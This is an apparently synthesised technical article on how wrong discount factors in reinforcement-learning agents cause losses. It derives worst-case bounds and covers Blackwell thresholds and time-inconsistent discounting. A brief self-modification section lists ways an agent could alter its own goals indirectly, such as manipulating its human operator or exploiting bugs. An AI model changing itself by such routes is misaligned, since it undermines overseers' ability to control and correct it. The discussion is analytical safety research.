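# Mistaken discount rates in long-horizon agents, and how discounting interacts with self-modification

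## Discount functions and what it means for one to be mistaken

A discount function is a rule that gives each future reward a weight based on when it arrives. Economists use discount functions to describe how people trade the present against the future. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns to act from rewards, engineers build one into most agents that have to plan over time. An agent with the wrong discount function can understand its environment perfectly and make no mistakes in choosing actions, but still do the wrong thing because it weights future rewards incorrectly. This error can affect more of the agent's behaviour as the horizon gets longer. If the agent can also modify itself, the discount function affects which modifications it rates as worthwhile.

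### The agent and its weighted sum

In the standard model, time runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent takes an action from a finite set, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the history (the record of everything the agent has seen and done) grows by one entry. A policy maps each history to the next action. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this model. Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 loses little generality, since one can rescale any bounded reward to fit that range.

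The agent multiplies each reward by the weight its discount function assigns and adds up the results. The value of a policy at a given moment is the expected total from then on, based on the agent's beliefs about what the environment might do. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the value of every policy without changing how the policies rank.

By far the most common choice is exponential discounting, which many papers call geometric. A single number γ between 0 and 1, the discount factor, shrinks a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

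V = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + … ]

If the agent earns the full reward of 1 at every step, the sum is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), the most any policy can achieve. A more intuitive measure of discounting is the half-life, ln 2 / (−ln γ), which is the number of steps after which a reward counts half as much.

| γ | Half-life (steps) | Maximum value | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of all the weight |
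|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The discount factor γ is easy to misread. A small increase from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer. The half-life is measured in steps, not seconds, so at γ = 0.99 it is a little over a minute for a controller that acts every second and more than two months for an agent that acts once a day. The maximum value also depends on γ, so a loss of 5 is half the maximum at γ = 0.9 but only 0.5% of it at γ = 0.999.

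This definition measures delay from the current step, so a reward is discounted less as it gets closer. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for 0.37 now, but it will count for the full 1 when it arrives. A loss that gets little weight now can therefore be large for whoever bears it later.

The term "discount rate" is also ambiguous. Many papers use it for γ itself. Lattimore and Hutter do so in their table of notation, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use "factor" and "rate" for the same quantity. An economist is more likely to mean something like an interest rate, (1−γ)/γ, which is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99 and rises as γ falls. It is safer to describe discounting as "steeper" when γ is smaller.

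### Why agents discount at all

One reason to discount future reward is that an agent that might run forever can collect an infinite total under many different policies, and so can't rank those policies by their totals. Discount weights that shrink fast enough keep every total finite.

The same shrinkage makes the calculation converge. A common way to find the best policy is to guess the value of every situation, then repeatedly revise each guess to the best available sum of the reward now and γ times the guessed value of what follows. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, which guarantees convergence with discounting but not without it. Cutting the error tenfold takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and may take about 2,300 at γ = 0.999.

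A lower γ also reduces the computation needed for planning. An agent that looks only τ steps ahead ignores at most a share γ^τ of the maximum value, so the last column of the table above gives the search depth that leaves out no more than 1%. Even at a depth of 44 steps, with two possible actions per step and no shortcuts, the agent must compare about 18 trillion sequences. Raising γ would require a deeper search, which gives engineers a reason not to raise it.

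Discounting can also represent the chance that the agent's run ends. Suppose the run ends with probability 1−γ at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent then survives to collect a reward k steps away with probability γ^k, and its expected undiscounted total before the end equals the discounted sum over an endless run. At γ = 0.99, the agent plans as if it had 100 steps left on average. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) extends this correspondence beyond exponential discounting by pairing a discount function with a hazard, meaning a pattern of risk over time. The exponential version fits only a constant risk. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it can misdescribe cases where the ending depends on the agent's situation or actions, which presumably include most of the ways real systems stop.

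Uncertainty about the future is the vaguest of the usual reasons for discounting. Tětek and colleagues list it as a motive, but value is already an expectation, so it accounts for the agent's doubts about later events before any discounting is applied. A discount factor can add a crude allowance for doubts the agent should have but doesn't.

Discounting is optional. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop the discount function and have the environment's rewards reflect whether early rewards matter more or delay is risky. The proposal is elegant and allows for much richer preferences about time, but it works only in environments whose rewards diminish over time. Lattimore and Hutter reply that an explicit discount function gives the person in charge a direct way to adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

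### Preference or convenience

These reasons differ in kind, and whether a discount function can be mistaken depends on which kind it rests on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds this difference between economics and reinforcement learning. Economists treat the discount factor, γ, as a fact about someone's preferences. Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from two axioms: preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates, and people prefer to have good things sooner. In reinforcement learning, γ is often a setting that the user tunes until the algorithm works well.

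Current practice supports Rawat. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusts the settings of an evolutionary search algorithm as the algorithm runs. The default discount factor is γ = 0.99, and larger factors help the agent plan further ahead but make learning less stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, states that the factor should ideally come from the task, but that practitioners lower it to make learning more stable, even when the objective contains no discounting.

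A person who really does care half as much about a reward 69 steps away has made no error, even if others dislike the preference. A discount function can be mistaken, however, if an engineer sets γ = 0.99 because training is stable at that value, on behalf of people who care how the system performs ten thousand steps on. The agent gives a reward at that distance a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is wrong by a standard outside the agent, namely what those people care about. Tětek and colleagues think powerful agents are likely to discount for "instrumental reasons" of this kind.

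A discount function is mistaken if it differs from the one the agent should use. When both functions are exponential, this means comparing the agent's discount factor γ with the true discount factor γ*, the factor that matches the preferences the agent is meant to serve. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes a similar distinction in work on learning what people want from their choices. It uses one symbol for the ground-truth factor and another for the factor used during learning. Researchers may infer the second factor from data or set it by hand.

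If the true aim involves no discounting, the plain sum of rewards may be infinite, but policies can be compared by their average reward per step instead. Another approach uses a result that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for every discount factor γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. Dewanto and Gallagher found the critical value to be about 0.83 in a small grid-navigation task. Learners with lower factors settled on worse policies, and those with higher factors learned more slowly. In that grid, an agent with γ = 0.9 would behave correctly despite its mistaken discount factor. The critical value varies between environments and is hard to compute even for someone who knows all of the environment's rules.

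### Too steep, too shallow, or the wrong shape

An agent must choose between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 1 in 50 steps, and no other rewards depend on the choice. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 0.61 now, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.005, so the agent takes the 0.5.

If the true discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, it discounts too steeply. Tětek and colleagues call such agents impatient. They analyse only this direction of error, reasoning that long-term optimisation is desirable but hard, so an agent will probably optimise over too short a horizon. The guess is reasonable, because convergence, stability and the computation needed for search are all reasons to lower γ, and there are few practical reasons to raise it.

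A discount factor below 1 can give an agent a preference that nobody asked for. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), an agent builds formulas meant to predict stock returns. The experiments tested discount factors (γ) of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 with two learning algorithms, using data for 300 large Chinese companies, and both algorithms did best at 1. Any smaller factor made the agent favour shorter formulas, so it stopped before reaching the more complex ones that might have predicted better.

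If the numbers are swapped, the agent discounts too little. The true factor is now 0.9, because the agent faces a 10% chance of shutdown at every step, but the agent uses 0.99. It turns down a certain reward of 0.5 to wait for one that it has about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving to collect. Researchers studying self-modifying agents have paid little attention to this error. Tětek and colleagues remark only that the same method would yield bounds for it.

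No choice of γ can correct an error in the shape of the discount function. Under exponential discounting, each additional step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, which often describes humans and animals better, a reward k steps away has the weight 1/(1 + κk), where κ sets the steepness. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) works out the case κ = 1, in which the first step of delay multiplies the weight by 1/2 and the tenth multiplies it by only 10/11. If these are the true weights and an engineer fits an exponential that matches them at a delay of 9 steps, where the weight is 0.1, then γ must be about 0.774. The agent then gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.774 instead of 0.5, and a reward 99 steps away a weight of 10⁻¹¹ instead of 0.01. It overvalues rewards in the near future and practically ignores those in the far future.

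Lattimore and Hutter also list other shapes, including a constant horizon, in which the agent counts the next H steps in full and ignores the rest, and a fixed lifetime, in which it counts everything in full up to a set date. Designers can give an agent a constant horizon without intending to, for example by writing a game-playing program that always searches the same number of moves ahead. Some of these shapes lead an agent to abandon its own plans partway through. The true preferences may also not fit any function of delay alone. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) credits Silviu Pitis with the argument that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference one might consider rational, and that the factor should be allowed to vary with the situation and the action.

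### Self-modification

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes the policy, goals or discount function that its later selves will use. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model it by splitting each action into what the agent does in the world and which policy or goal it will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself picks its current policy or goal again. Their examples range from a program that rewrites its own source code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial to a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count, because a program that revises its estimates with experience still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. Engineers already build agents that modify themselves directly. The coding agents in *Evaluation-Free Recursive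 Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) alter their own runtime components, under written instructions to make one focused change at a time and not to change the tests. An agent can also modify itself without access to its own code. Tětek and colleagues include indirect routes, such as manipulating the human operator, exploiting bugs, or influencing the development of a future AI, and they expect that even weak means could have large effects, given enough knowledge and time.

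## How much an agent loses by discounting at the wrong rate

A mistaken discount factor does the most damage when an agent faces a choice it can't take back. Suppose the agent has two options. With the early option, it gets the full reward of 1 at every step for n steps and then nothing for ever. With the late option, it gets nothing for n steps and then the full reward for ever. The discounted sums are:

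early option = (1 − γⁿ)/(1−γ)

late option = γⁿ/(1−γ)

An exponential agent with discount factor γ gives the first n steps the same total weight as all later steps when γⁿ = 1/2, which happens when n is one half-life. So given a choice between a reward at each of the first n steps and the same reward at every step after that, it takes the early option if n is more than one half-life and the late option if n is less.

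At γ = 0.9 the half-life is 6.6 steps, so the agent waits if the early spell lasts six steps and takes the early reward if it lasts seven. In the seven-step case, it values the early option at 5.2 and the late option at 4.8. If the true discount factor is 0.99, the early option is worth 6.8 and the late one 93.2. The agent then loses 86.4, out of a maximum of 100, by choosing an option it valued only 0.4 higher.

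An agent that discounts too little gives up too much early reward for later reward. At γ = 0.995 the half-life is 138.3 steps, so the agent will turn down full reward for the first 138 steps to get full reward on every step after that. If the true factor is 0.99, it has chosen an option worth 25 over one worth 75.

The agent loses value only because the choice is irreversible. If the late option stayed open after the early rewards ended, the agent with γ = 0.9 would lose nothing. It would collect its seven early rewards, wait seven steps without reward because that was now the only way to earn more, and then earn the full reward for ever. That sequence has a true value of 93.7, slightly more than going straight to the late option.

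### The worst case as an optimisation problem

No other arrangement of rewards makes an impatient agent lose much more than this arrangement does. This follows from Theorem 13 of Tětek and colleagues, which gives the exact worst case for an agent whose discount factor γ is smaller than the true factor γ*.

The proof compares two agents that start from the same history and hold the same beliefs. Both are perfect optimizers, meaning that they always choose what is best by their own discounted reckoning, but one uses γ* and the other uses γ. Let dₜ be the expected reward at step t under the truly best policy minus the expected reward at that step under the impatient agent's policy. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, every dₜ lies between −1 and 1. The impatient agent preferred its own policy, so the truly best policy can't come out ahead by that agent's weights. The largest possible loss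 therefore solves this problem:

maximise d₁ + γ\*d₂ + γ\*²d₃ + …

subject to d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … ≤ 0, with every dₜ between −1 and 1

To solve it, take any two steps i and j, with i earlier than j. Raise d at the later step by a small amount s, and lower d at the earlier step by γ^(j−i)·s. By the impatient agent's weights these two changes cancel, so the constraint still holds. By the true weights, the loss changes by

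s · γ\*^(i−1) · (γ\*^(j−i) − γ^(j−i))

This is positive because γ* is larger than γ, so any solution that allows such a swap is not the worst case. A solution allows no such swap only when d is −1 at every step before some step k and +1 at every step after it, though dₖ itself can lie between the two. The worst case is therefore again a choice between early and late reward. The constraint must also hold with equality, because otherwise one could increase the loss by raising an early dₜ.

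Equality fixes k as the agent's half-life rounded up to a whole step. Adding up the true weights then gives the bound:

loss ≤ (γ\*^k + γ\*^(k−1) − 1)/(1−γ\*) − γ\*^(k−1) · (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(γ^(k−1)(1−γ))

The first fraction covers the steps before and after k, and the rest covers step k. With γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99, k is 7 and d at step 7 is −0.18. The bound is 87.2, slightly above the 86.4 from the choice with whole steps. The 87.2 bound is tight because some rewards produce exactly this loss.

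Tětek and colleagues need this special method because their usual one fails here. For agents with wrong goals or wrong beliefs, they use a lemma: if an agent's estimate of every policy's value is within some margin of the truth, the policy it chooses is worse than the best one by at most twice that margin. But discounting at 0.9 instead of 0.99 can make an estimate wrong by as much as 90. The lemma then gives a bound of 180, which is useless because no agent can lose more than 100.

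### The loss in half-lives

The exact bound is awkward to read, but it simplifies if one ignores the rounding of k. Let h be the agent's half-life and h* the true one. When the early spell lasts h steps, the true value of the late option minus that of the early option is (2γ\*^h − 1)/(1−γ\*). The true weight of a reward halves every h* steps, so γ\*^h equals 2^(−h/h\*). As a share of the maximum value 1/(1−γ\*), the worst-case loss is therefore about

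2^(1−h/h\*) − 1 for an impatient agent

1 − 2^(1−h/h\*) for an agent that is too patient

Tětek and colleagues don't state their result in this form, and they don't work out the second case, in which the agent is too patient. That case follows from the same argument with the swaps reversed. The worst environment for such an agent rewards the truly best policy early and the agent late.

They also give an approximation for γ close to 1, (2γ\*^(1/lg γ) − 1)/(1−γ\*), where lg is the logarithm to base 2. The exponent seems to lack a minus sign. For γ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.99, the printed version gives a loss of 113.7, which is more than the maximum of 100. When both factors are 0.99, and the agent therefore makes no mistake, it gives a loss of 300. With the exponent changed to −1/lg γ, which is the half-life h, the approximation gives 87.20 for the first pair, where the exact formula gives 87.18.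 It gives zero when the factors are equal.

For a true discount factor of 0.99, the worst cases are:

| Agent's γ | Half-life (steps) | Direction of error | Worst-case loss (share of maximum value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | too steep | 87% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | too steep | 75% |
| 0.98 | 34.3 | too steep | 42% |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | none | 0% |
| 0.995 | 138.3 | too shallow | 50% |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | too shallow | 99.8% |

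The loss depends only on the ratio of the two half-lives, so you can't judge it from the difference between the discount factors alone. An agent that uses γ = 0.99 when its true factor is 0.999 is off by less than 0.01 but can still lose about 87%, the same as an agent that uses 0.9 when its true factor is 0.99. Small errors in the half-life are tolerable, since an agent whose half-life is 10% too short or too long can lose about 7%.

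An agent can lose more by using a half-life that is too long, which makes it too patient, than by using one that is too short by the same factor. In the worst case, it loses 83% of the maximum when its half-life is eight times too short and 99% when its half-life is eight times too long.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) independently supports the upper half of the table. It distinguishes the discount factor people use to judge a policy from the one an agent plans with. When the agent's model of the environment is accurate, the paper's bound on the loss reduces to 1/(1−γ\*) − 1/(1−γ), the gap between the maximum values under the two factors. This gives 90%, 80% and 50% for the three impatient agents in the table, each slightly above the exact figure.

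One can derive the bound without solving an optimisation problem. Because rewards are never negative, a smaller discount factor never overstates a policy's true value, so the impatient agent's policy is worth at least the agent's estimate of it. That estimate is at least as high as the agent's estimate for the best policy, which is below the best policy's true value by at most the gap. The agent therefore loses at most the gap. This bound is slightly loose because the argument allows the agent to undervalue early rewards that it counts almost in full.

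All these percentages are shares of the maximum value, which an agent could earn only by getting the full reward at every step. In many situations the most an agent can earn is much less than that, and even a modest error in its discount factor can make it lose nearly all of that amount. Suppose the agent must choose between a single reward of 0.9 now and the full reward at every step forever, starting in 200 steps. At γ = 0.98 the later rewards are worth 0.88, so the agent takes the 0.9. At the true factor of 0.99 they are worth 13.4, so the agent has lost 12.5% of the maximum value but 93% of what it could have earned. With longer delays and smaller immediate rewards, the second percentage approaches 100% for any factor below the true one.

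### When the true preferences don't discount

Many people who set a discount factor for an agent would say they care about its performance next year as much as its performance today. In that case the true half-life, h*, is infinite. For any fixed h, the ratio h/h* approaches zero as h* grows, so the worst-case loss approaches 100%.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 can choose between a reward of 1 per step for 693 steps, followed by nothing, and no reward for 693 steps, followed by 1 per step forever. It chooses the first option. After a million steps it has collected 693, whereas the second option would have yielded 999,307. Its average reward per step falls towards 0 instead of rising towards 1. Raising γ to 0.999999 fixes this choice, but the agent would make the same mistake if the initial period lasted about 693,000 steps. The problem remains for any fixed γ below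 1, because the important rewards can always come after the discount's half-life.

Tětek and colleagues accept that other ways of adding up future value would suit long-term aims better than discounting. They keep discounting in their model because the alternatives are not well developed and open-ended AI algorithms use none of them except a finite time horizon.

### Age and self-modification

The bound in Theorem 13 doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running. An exponential agent measures delay from the present, so it gives the next hundred steps the same weights at step one million as at step one. The proof also works from any history the agent has reached, regardless of how it got there. An old agent therefore faces the same maximisation problem as a new one.

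The theorem rules out a steady worsening of the agent's decisions, but the consequences of an old decision can last for ever. Tětek and colleagues measure the loss at each moment against the best the agent could still achieve from then on, so the measure leaves out rewards that earlier decisions have put out of reach. In the seven-step example, the impatient agent can get no more rewards after step seven, so its measured loss from then on is zero. An agent that had waited would at that point hold a stream of rewards worth 100. An agent that keeps meeting new irreversible choices can also keep making new mistakes.

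The same bound holds if the agent can rewrite its own policy. Suppose a perfect optimizer with γ = 0.9 installs a policy that, at some later step t, is worth δ less than the best available by the agent's own weights. Valued from the first step, the original plan then falls short by γ^(t−1)·δ times the probability of reaching that situation. A perfect optimizer accepts no shortfall, so δ must be zero wherever the agent thinks it might end up. Each later self is therefore still a perfect optimizer by the same mistaken weights, and Theorem 13 applies to it too. An ε-optimizer, whose choices may be worth up to ε less than the best, lacks this guarantee.

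The argument relies on two assumptions that Everitt and colleagues introduced when they proved the general result for perfect optimizers. The agent must foresee what a modification will do and judge it by its current preferences. Its rewards and beliefs must also be modification-independent, meaning they depend on what happens in the world and not on which policy the agent has installed. If the environment rewarded agents for installing bad policies, a perfect optimizer might well install one.

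### When a wrong rate does no harm

In many environments, a mistaken discount factor changes nothing. For example, suppose a worn machine earns 0.5 at every step. Its controller can leave it running or shut it down for a ten-step repair, after which it earns 1 at every step forever. Leaving it running is worth 0.5/(1−γ) and repairing it is worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ), so the controller should repair the machine if γ¹⁰ is more than 0.5, which means γ is above about 0.933.

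If the true factor is 0.99, a controller with γ = 0.95 repairs the machine and loses nothing, though it would lose 75% in the worst environment. A controller with γ = 0.9 leaves the machine worn and loses 40% of the maximum value, earning 50 instead of 90.4. The controller repairs the machine for any factor between 0.933 and 1.

Thresholds like this one exist in every finite Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states and actions where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Under a fixed policy, the value of each state is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a given state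 is also such a ratio, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so their ranking can change at only finitely many values of γ.

A mistaken factor is harmless if no such crossing point lies between it and the true factor. The ranking doesn't change above the last crossing point, and this explains Blackwell's result that one policy stays best for every factor close enough to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also maximizes average reward per step, so it suits true preferences without discounting.

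Below the last crossing point, moving closer to the true factor can make an agent worse. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which an agent chooses once among three actions. The first pays 1 immediately. The second pays 6 one step later and then costs 8 at the step after that. The third pays 8/3 and then costs 16/9, at the same two delays. (One could rescale these rewards to the usual range of 0 to 1.) The three values are:

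first = 1

second = 6γ − 8γ²

third = (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

The first action is best when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2. Between those values the second action is best, because the agent gives the 6 on the next step enough weight to prefer it but discounts the 8 on the following step too heavily for it to change the choice. If the true factor is 0.6, an agent with γ = 0.2 chooses correctly, while an agent with γ = 0.4 chooses wrongly despite being closer to the true factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that, given enough states, the better of two policies can switch at any chosen list of thresholds.

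The third action matters only at γ = 3/4, where it ties with the first. An agent with exactly that discount factor might choose it, although it is worse at every larger factor. This is why Grand-Clément and Petrik distinguish two thresholds. A Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal from the lower threshold onward, here 1/2, while every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal above the higher one, here 3/4. They call the higher threshold the Blackwell discount factor, and note that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often treated the two as the same.

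### How close to 1 is close enough

The safe discount factor depends on the environment, so an engineer can know that one exists without knowing its value. If the machine's repair takes 1,000 steps instead of ten, the threshold rises from 0.933 to 0.9993. No single factor below 1 is high enough for every finite environment, although each environment has one that is, so an agent that discounts can still lose everything when the true preferences don't discount.

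Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a factor that is guaranteed to be safe from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. Their formula is extremely conservative. For a problem with three states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a factor of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, or a half-life of some 16 quadrillion steps, although the actual threshold is far lower. The formula is still useful in theory because some methods can find the best policy at such a factor in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

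In larger problems, part of this caution is justified. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves on the earlier bounds and reviews how close to 1 the true thresholds can be. It covers two-player games, which include Markov decision processes as the one-player case. With random transitions and n states, the horizon 1/(1−γ) at the Blackwell threshold can be on the order of 2^(n/3), or roughly a billion steps at 90 states. These examples are specially built, and nothing suggests that ordinary problems behave this way, but they rule out any reassuring rule of thumb based on the number of states alone.

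People who care only about the average reward per step can use a shorter horizon, because gains and losses over a finite stretch don't change the long-run average. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result that a horizon of 8Wn³ is enough for deterministic games with n states and whole-number rewards between −W and W. With ten states and rewards between −1 and 1, that means a discount factor of 0.999875. For Markov decision processes, *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) proves an upper bound on the discount factor needed and shows by example that the bound is tight. Because this bound is hard to compute, the paper also gives a weaker one that can be computed efficiently for ergodic processes, in which the agent can't get permanently stuck in one part of the environment.

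A threshold can also lie close to 1 in a tiny problem if two options are nearly equal. Suppose the repair takes a single step, and the worn machine earns 0.999 per step instead of 0.5. The controller should now repair it only if γ is above 0.999. Raising the worn machine's earnings toward 1 moves the threshold as close to 1 as we like without adding states. That is why Allamigeon and colleagues have to restrict the rewards to whole numbers of limited size and the probabilities to fractions with a common denominator. Being on the wrong side of this threshold does little harm, though, because a controller that never repairs the machine loses less than 0.1% of the maximum value, whatever the true factor is.

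So an agent can fall below the Blackwell factor and still lose little, and the structure of the environment helps to determine how much. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of an environment that limit the loss when the agent's model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, build on their work. One feature is how far the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. The other is how much the values of different states vary. If γ_B is the Blackwell factor, p is the largest share of probability that a change of action can shift, and κ is the largest difference in value between two states under the agent's own factor, the loss judged at γ_B is at most

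p · κ · (γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B)(1 − γ_B(1 − p))]

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and both features at their largest (p = 1 and κ = 10), this bound is 90 out of 100, the same as the general bound from 2015. If an action can shift at most 1% of the probability and no two states differ in value by more than 1, the bound falls to 4.5. Lefebvre and Durand tighten it further by counting only the states where the short-horizon policy and the Blackwell-optimal policy choose different actions. Their bound is zero for any discount factor above γ_B.

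If actions don't affect the next state, p is zero, and even an agent with γ = 0, which considers only the immediate reward, loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that some recommender systems are close to this case. If today's recommendation doesn't affect how tomorrow's turns out, the system can treat each one as a separate problem.

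## Agents whose plans change because the discount function has the wrong shape

An exponential agent with the wrong discount factor makes a bad plan and carries it out. An agent with a non-exponential discount function may also abandon its plan partway through, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t days away by 1/(1 + κt), with κ = 0.2. It can have a reward of 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, and it doesn't have to commit until day 30.

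| When the agent compares them | Value of the 100 | Value of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Day 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 91.7 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the reward of 110, but on day 30 it takes the reward of 100 instead. The extra day of waiting reduces a reward's weight by less than 3% when it is a month away, but by 17% on the day itself. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 study by Green, Fristoe and Myerson for the same reversal in people, with the same sums in dollars.

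An exponential agent can't reverse its choice in this way. Each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, whether that day is tomorrow or a month off. So however far off the rewards are, the agent prefers the 110 if γ is above 0.909 and the 100 if γ is below it.

### Which discount functions keep plans stable

Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent choice among functions that depend on delay alone. For any other such function, some environment exists in which the agent's best plan changes as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the journal version of their 2011 paper, extend the result to agents whose discount function changes with age. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each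 age k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for every date t from k onward

In words, the weights at each age must be a rescaling of the weights the agent started with.

Half of the proof is immediate, because rescaling the weights doesn't change how policies rank. For the other half, if the weights at age k are not a rescaling of the original ones, then the relative weight of some pair of dates has changed. In the example above, day 31 counts 0.972 times as much as day 30 when the agent looks ahead from day 0, but only 0.833 times as much once day 30 arrives. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 0.9 on day 30 or a reward of 1 on day 31. Since 0.9 is between 0.833 and 0.972, the agent prefers on day 0 to wait for the larger reward, but on day 30 it prefers the smaller one. The same reversal can be produced for any change in relative weight by offering a later reward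 of 1 against an earlier reward whose size is between the old and new ratios.

Strotz's result follows from the condition. If weights depend only on delay, an agent at age 2 gives date t+1 the same weight it gave date t at age 1. The condition requires this weight to be α₂ times the weight the agent gave date t+1 at age 1. Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α₂, so discounting is exponential.

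Other functions pass the test if they attach weights to dates instead of delays. A fixed lifetime does this because the date after which rewards stop counting never moves. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid inconsistency, and notes that a fixed-length horizon that moves forward with the agent would bring the inconsistency back. Power discounting gives a reward at date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. When β is close to 1, an agent of age 10 gives a reward 10 steps ahead a little under half the weight of a current one, and an agent of age 1,000 gives the same relative weight to a reward 1,000 steps ahead. The agent becomes more far-sighted with age without abandoning its earlier plans.

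A time-consistent agent can still have the wrong weights. An agent with γ = 0.9 is time-consistent even when the true factor is 0.99, so nobody will catch its error by watching for changes of plan. If the true preferences are stable, a reversal without new information does show that the agent made an error, but not which of the two choices was wrong. The agent in the example was right on day 0 if the true discount rate is 1% a day, and right on day 30 if it is 10% a day.

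### An agent that postpones for ever

The most extreme failure in Lattimore and Hutter involves an agent that counts the current reward and the next one in full and ignores everything later. At each step it can collect a reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gets nothing while it waits and nothing more after it collects.

At the first step the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step it could collect the 2/3, but it can now see a reward of 3/4 one step ahead, so it waits again. A slightly larger reward is always one step away, so the agent keeps planning to collect at the next step and never collects anything.

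An exponential agent in the same environment values cashing in after n steps of waiting at γⁿ(n+1)/(n+2). This value has a maximum because the rewards never exceed 1 while the weights γⁿ shrink towards zero. With γ = 0.9, the agent waits two steps and takes a reward of 3/4. With γ = 0.999, it waits 30 steps and takes 31/32. When that step arrives, the agent ranks its remaining options as it did at the start, so it cashes in as planned.

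Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in them, presumably because few strategic games keep offering something slightly better for waiting one more move. Its rarity in games is little reason to expect consistency from agents with open-ended tasks, which may always have one more useful preparation to make.

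### Small departures from consistency

Computers round numbers, so even an exponential agent doesn't apply exactly the same relative weights at every age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small discrepancies do little damage. Let Δₖ be the total change in the weights of all dates still ahead when the agent passes from age k to age k+1. Then the agent's loss, measured by the weights it had at the start, satisfies

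loss ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁

where t is the first date from which no policy can expect to collect more than ε by those original weights.

The theorem guarantees that when an exponential agent uses a deep but limited search, the errors from cutting it off don't accumulate as the agent keeps replanning. With γ = 0.9 and a search depth of 44 steps, for example, the changes in weight add up to about 0.1, against a maximum value of 10.

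The bound is nearly tight. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the current reward and counts later ones in full up to a fixed date. It can start a stream of almost full rewards at any step, but the stream available at the next step is always slightly better, so it keeps putting off the start. If the fixed date is set so that t is 12, the agent initially expects a value of almost 10 and gets nothing, while the bound is barely above 10.

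The theorem may guarantee nothing for discount functions that are far from consistent. For example, it limits the two-step postponer's loss to 2, when only 2/3 was at stake by that agent's original weights. Tětek and colleagues found the exact worst case for a mistaken discount factor, but Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment is worst for a given inconsistent agent. Their measure also uses the youngest self's weights, which is reasonable only if those weights are correct.

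### Agents that foresee their own changes of mind

The two-step postponer is naive. At every step it picks the plan that is best by its current weights and assumes it will follow through. An agent that knew how its weights were going to change could do better. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent weights the first three rewards 2, 1 and 2 at step one. At step two it will weight the second reward 3 and the third reward 1. It has these options:

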